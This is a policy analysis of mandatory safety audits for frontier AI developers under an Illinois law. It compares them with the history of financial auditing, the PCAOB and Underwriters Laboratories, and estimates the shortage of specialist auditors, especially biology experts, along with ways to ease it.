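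Private demand is also weaker for AI safety audits than it was for financial audits. Companies bought financial audits to win investors' trust, and Bourveau and colleagues found that shares in audited companies were easier to trade. A frontier developer has less to gain from proving that its model won't help someone build a biological weapon, because most of the possible victims are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Without a mandate, the share of developers that buy audits is therefore unlikely to reach 80 percent, and the rest would probably include some of the most careless.

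### A supervisor for auditors after Enron

American accountants largely regulated themselves until Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. The PCAOB opened on January 6, 2003, with four board members and four staff, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors*.

The PCAOB started small, and by September it had hired 20 inspectors to examine 16 audits, four from each of the Big Four accounting firms. Its chairman told Congress that even this limited round had uncovered "significant audit and accounting issues" (Accounting Today, *PCAOB Found "Significant Audit and Accounting Issues" in Big Four Inspections*). By October 22 the PCAOB had registered 598 firms, and in 2004 it began full inspections of the nine largest firms and 91 smaller ones.

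Congress created the PCAOB to supervise auditors about seventy years after the audit mandate, but the PCAOB sent out its first inspectors only nine months after opening, so a government can evidently build this kind of institution quickly. However, according to the SEC Historical Society, the PCAOB looked for inspectors with at least 9 to 12 years of audit experience and had former partners of the big firms design its inspections. A supervisor for frontier AI auditors couldn't recruit this way, because nobody has nine years' experience of auditing frontier developers.

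### Underwriters Laboratories

Product testing in the United States began without a mandate. William Henry Merrill Jr., an electrical engineer, inspected wiring at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893 and opened a testing laboratory the next year. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, he started with two employees, $350 of equipment and modest support from two fire insurers' organisations. The insurers had reason to pay because they lost money when faulty wiring burned down a building.

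The laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), ran its first test in March 1894 and published its first safety standard, for fire doors, in 1903 (UL Research Institutes' *129 Years*). At the end of that year, a fire at Chicago's Iroquois Theatre killed about 600 people. The theatre's extinguishers had been useless, and UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago's Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire* gives this as one reason UL began labelling products in 1906.

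Government supervision took much longer. Rules from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, required or implied that only UL and one other laboratory, Factory Mutual, could certify certain products. According to OSHA, other laboratories complained that this cost them business. OSHA adopted a procedure for recognising laboratories in 1973 but never put it into effect. *Safety Testing* (1988) replaced that procedure, removed the two names from 23 provisions, and set up a mandatory process for recognising any qualified laboratory.

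Demand from insurers came first. Testing began within a year, the first standard came nine years later, and a working system of official recognition took 94 years. UL's engineers learned to test products before they wrote standards, and AI evaluators could do the same. OSHA's experience also suggests that if a state names today's few evaluators in law, those names could stay there long after competitors appear.

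Insurers could create some demand for AI audits too. Some are starting to exclude harm from AI while others sell special cover for it, according to Brundage and colleagues, who want governments to settle quickly which exclusions to allow. Insurers that knew they would have to pay for such harm could insist on audits. But they are better at pricing familiar risks, such as a faulty AI product, than the uncertain risks of frontier development.

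Neither history includes a mandate that created a profession from nothing, or a full set of standards that came before the practice. More recent mandates had mixed results. Large platforms in the EU got their first audit reports within about a year, but the auditors often avoided the hardest judgements, and stricter rules for medical devices left thousands of manufacturers waiting for certificates. Whether a mandate is workable depends on how much work it requires from the people available. Brundage and colleagues suggest that government agencies start by requiring audits of the AI they buy for health or defence, which would give auditors paid practice. This wouldn't reach developers that don't sell to governments, so it can't replace a mandate.

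### How many specialists Illinois would need

Nobody yet knows how many developers Illinois's audit duty will cover, but five to 12 is a reasonable estimate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed notable frontier models from eight developers: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI. Some of these may fall below Illinois's thresholds for computing power or revenue, or outside its jurisdiction, and other large companies may have crossed both thresholds since.

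In the low case, each developer has an AAL-1 audit, the least demanding of the four proposed levels, and each audit takes four specialists two months. In the high case, each developer has an AAL-2 audit, which takes ten specialists nine months. These numbers exclude the accountants who would examine approvals and other controls. The United States has well over half a million certified accountants, so they are not scarce.

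To estimate the supply of auditors, suppose there are four evaluation organisations the size of METR, with 35 staff each, and half of the staff are specialists. That makes 70 specialists. If research, pre-release tests and work for governments take up two-thirds of their time, they have 280 person-months a year left for audits.

Some skills will be much rarer than others. Suppose only four of the 70 can judge whether a developer's biological-weapons tests were good enough, and each audit needs one of them throughout.

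| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 5 | 12 |
| Specialists per audit | 4 | 10 |
| Length of audit | 2 months | 9 months |
| Specialist time needed | 40 person-months | 1,080 person-months |
| Specialist time available | 280 person-months | 280 person-months |
| Biology expertise needed | 10 person-months | 108 person-months |
| Biology expertise available | 16 person-months | 16 person-months |

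In the low case, the audits would use about 14 percent of the specialists' available time but 63 percent of the biology experts'. If all five developers wanted their audits in the same three months, the biology experts would have 4 person-months to do 10 person-months of work. In the high case, the audits would need almost four times the available specialist time and almost seven times the available biology experts' time. Even if all 70 specialists worked on nothing else, they could supply only 840 of the 1,080 person-months needed.

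Rare skill is therefore the tighter limit in both cases, though this depends on how many specialists are assumed to have expertise in biology. If seven of the 70 did, the two shortages in the high case would be equally severe. The supply could also be smaller than assumed, because an evaluator who tested a model before release shouldn't audit the same developer. AI agents could reduce the hours needed by reading logs and transcripts, but a specialist would still have to check their work and judge whether the developer's tests were sound.

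Illinois can therefore probably have basic audits of every covered developer in 2028, but not thorough ones.

### Making scarce experts go further

Illinois has already postponed its first audits by a year. More delay would help only if people used the time to train auditors, and developers would go unaudited in the meantime. Staggering the audits would do more than delay to ease the shortage of the rarest specialists.

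Before the Second World War, most American companies ended their financial year on December 31, so audit firms hired many temporary staff for a few months each winter. After the McKesson & Robbins fraud, the SEC criticised this practice and the staff's lack of training, and many companies moved the end of their financial year. Illinois's Act doesn't specify when an auditor must finish, so developers could spread their audits over the year without an amendment. The public would then wait longer for some reports than for others, which would make it harder to compare developers.

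Auditors could also start with narrower audits, as the PCAOB did with its first 16. They could concentrate on promises with dates and numbers and work at AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a starting point. The Act allows this because it sets no level of assurance. Giving all 12 developers in the high case the shorter audit would cut the work from 1,080 person-months to 96 and rely less on untested methods.

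A narrow audit will miss more, and readers may mistake it for a full one. The narrow requirement could also become permanent. Bommasani and colleagues warn that early policy choices can shape a system for a long time. Legislators could reduce this risk by setting a date for the move to AAL-2.

Even these shorter audits would need 24 person-months of biology expertise, but only 16 are available. Secondments, in which experts leave their usual jobs for a few months, could fill this gap. Six biologists on two-month secondments would add 12 person-months, enough to cover all 12 audits. Brundage and colleagues see universities as a promising source of these experts, because many researchers have the technical skills and could use the extra income. People without an auditor's credential could do limited technical work under someone who has one.

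Secondments have drawbacks too. The experts would need training and security checks, and some might hope for a job at the developer they were examining. Experts seconded from a rival developer would understand the tests best, but few companies would let a competitor's employee see their safety records. Borrowing government evaluators would avoid that problem but leave fewer people to do the government's own testing.

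### Who pays and who chooses

Public or pooled funding mainly helps make auditors more independent, and it can keep new evaluators in business until they have enough clients. The PCAOB is a useful model because listed American companies pay it a fee based on their market value, so the accounting firms it inspects don't control its income. In the first year, the 1,000 largest companies paid about 87 percent of the total. A similar levy on AI developers could pay auditors directly. But funding can't quickly produce more experts, and whoever runs the fund would have to decide how much to pay for each audit.

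Anthropic proposes either government funding or a common industry fund, along with grants for organisations that want to become evaluators. Under its proposal, the government would publish standards for evaluators and explore licensing them. To stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator, agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the quality of their public reasoning and assign the highest-rated ones at random, especially in high-stakes cases. An agency could also penalise a developer whose evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access.

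Anthropic would itself be evaluated under these rules, and some of its proposals go against its interest. It would lose some control over who evaluates it, and it opposes giving developers immunity from state lawsuits in return for following a federal law.

The timing is the weakest part of Anthropic's proposal. The PCAOB needed more than nine months to register firms from an established profession, and registration is much simpler than judging competence. Under Anthropic's six-month deadline, evaluators would probably start work before the government could license them, and the first ratings would be based on little past work. Strict entry rules would also shrink an already small supply of evaluators, as NTIA warned. A provisional licence open to teams whose members together have the necessary skills would exclude fewer of them.

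### Holding auditors to account

Inspecting auditors makes careless or biased work easier to catch, but an inspector needs much the same expertise as an auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access as the first. In the low case, repeating one audit would take 8 person-months. In the high case, repeating three of the 12 audits would take 270 person-months, nearly all the specialist time available. An inspector could save time by reviewing the auditor's working papers, if developers allow auditors to keep any.

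Inspection also costs money. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Four Top Accounting Watchdog's List* reported that the PCAOB had a 2003 budget of $36.6 million to oversee about 700 firms. An AI equivalent would inspect far fewer firms but would still need experts in every major risk.

An inspector can also weaken over time. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) reports that the firm had too little evidence for its opinion in 26 percent of inspected Big Four audits in the 2022 and 2023 inspections, 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. Earlier trends pointed to between 14 and 17 percent for 2025, and the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

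The SEC had meanwhile replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The author suspects that inspectors or their superiors became more lenient, but concedes that this is speculation because the law keeps the process confidential. The firms may instead have improved. Outsiders would have the same doubt about an AI supervisor unless it published enough of its findings for them to check.

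Liability gives auditors a financial reason to be careful. Before 1933, investors could generally sue an auditor only for fraud or gross negligence. The Securities Act of 1933 let them sue for ordinary negligence too. Illinois's Act has no penalty for careless auditors, so some liability would help. But auditors can respond by promising less. Bourveau and colleagues found that American auditors began to lower readers' expectations of their reports around this time, and that a prominent lawsuit against an auditor had strengthened the trend. Small evaluators might also turn down the riskiest developers, because one lost case could bankrupt them.

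A safe harbour, which protects people from legal action if they meet certain conditions, could keep these evaluators in the market. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting auditors and researchers who work in good faith and follow agreed practices from lawsuits and from losing their accounts with a developer. This would improve auditors' access to AI systems as well as increase the supply of auditors, and developers could offer most of the protection by contract without waiting for a law. But if the protection were too broad, victims might be unable to recover damages from either the auditor or the developer.

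Other proposals, like the original version of California's SB 813, would instead give developers some legal protection if they submit to an audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving broad legal protection in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off. As long as qualified auditors are this scarce, many of the audits bought for legal protection would probably be of that kind.
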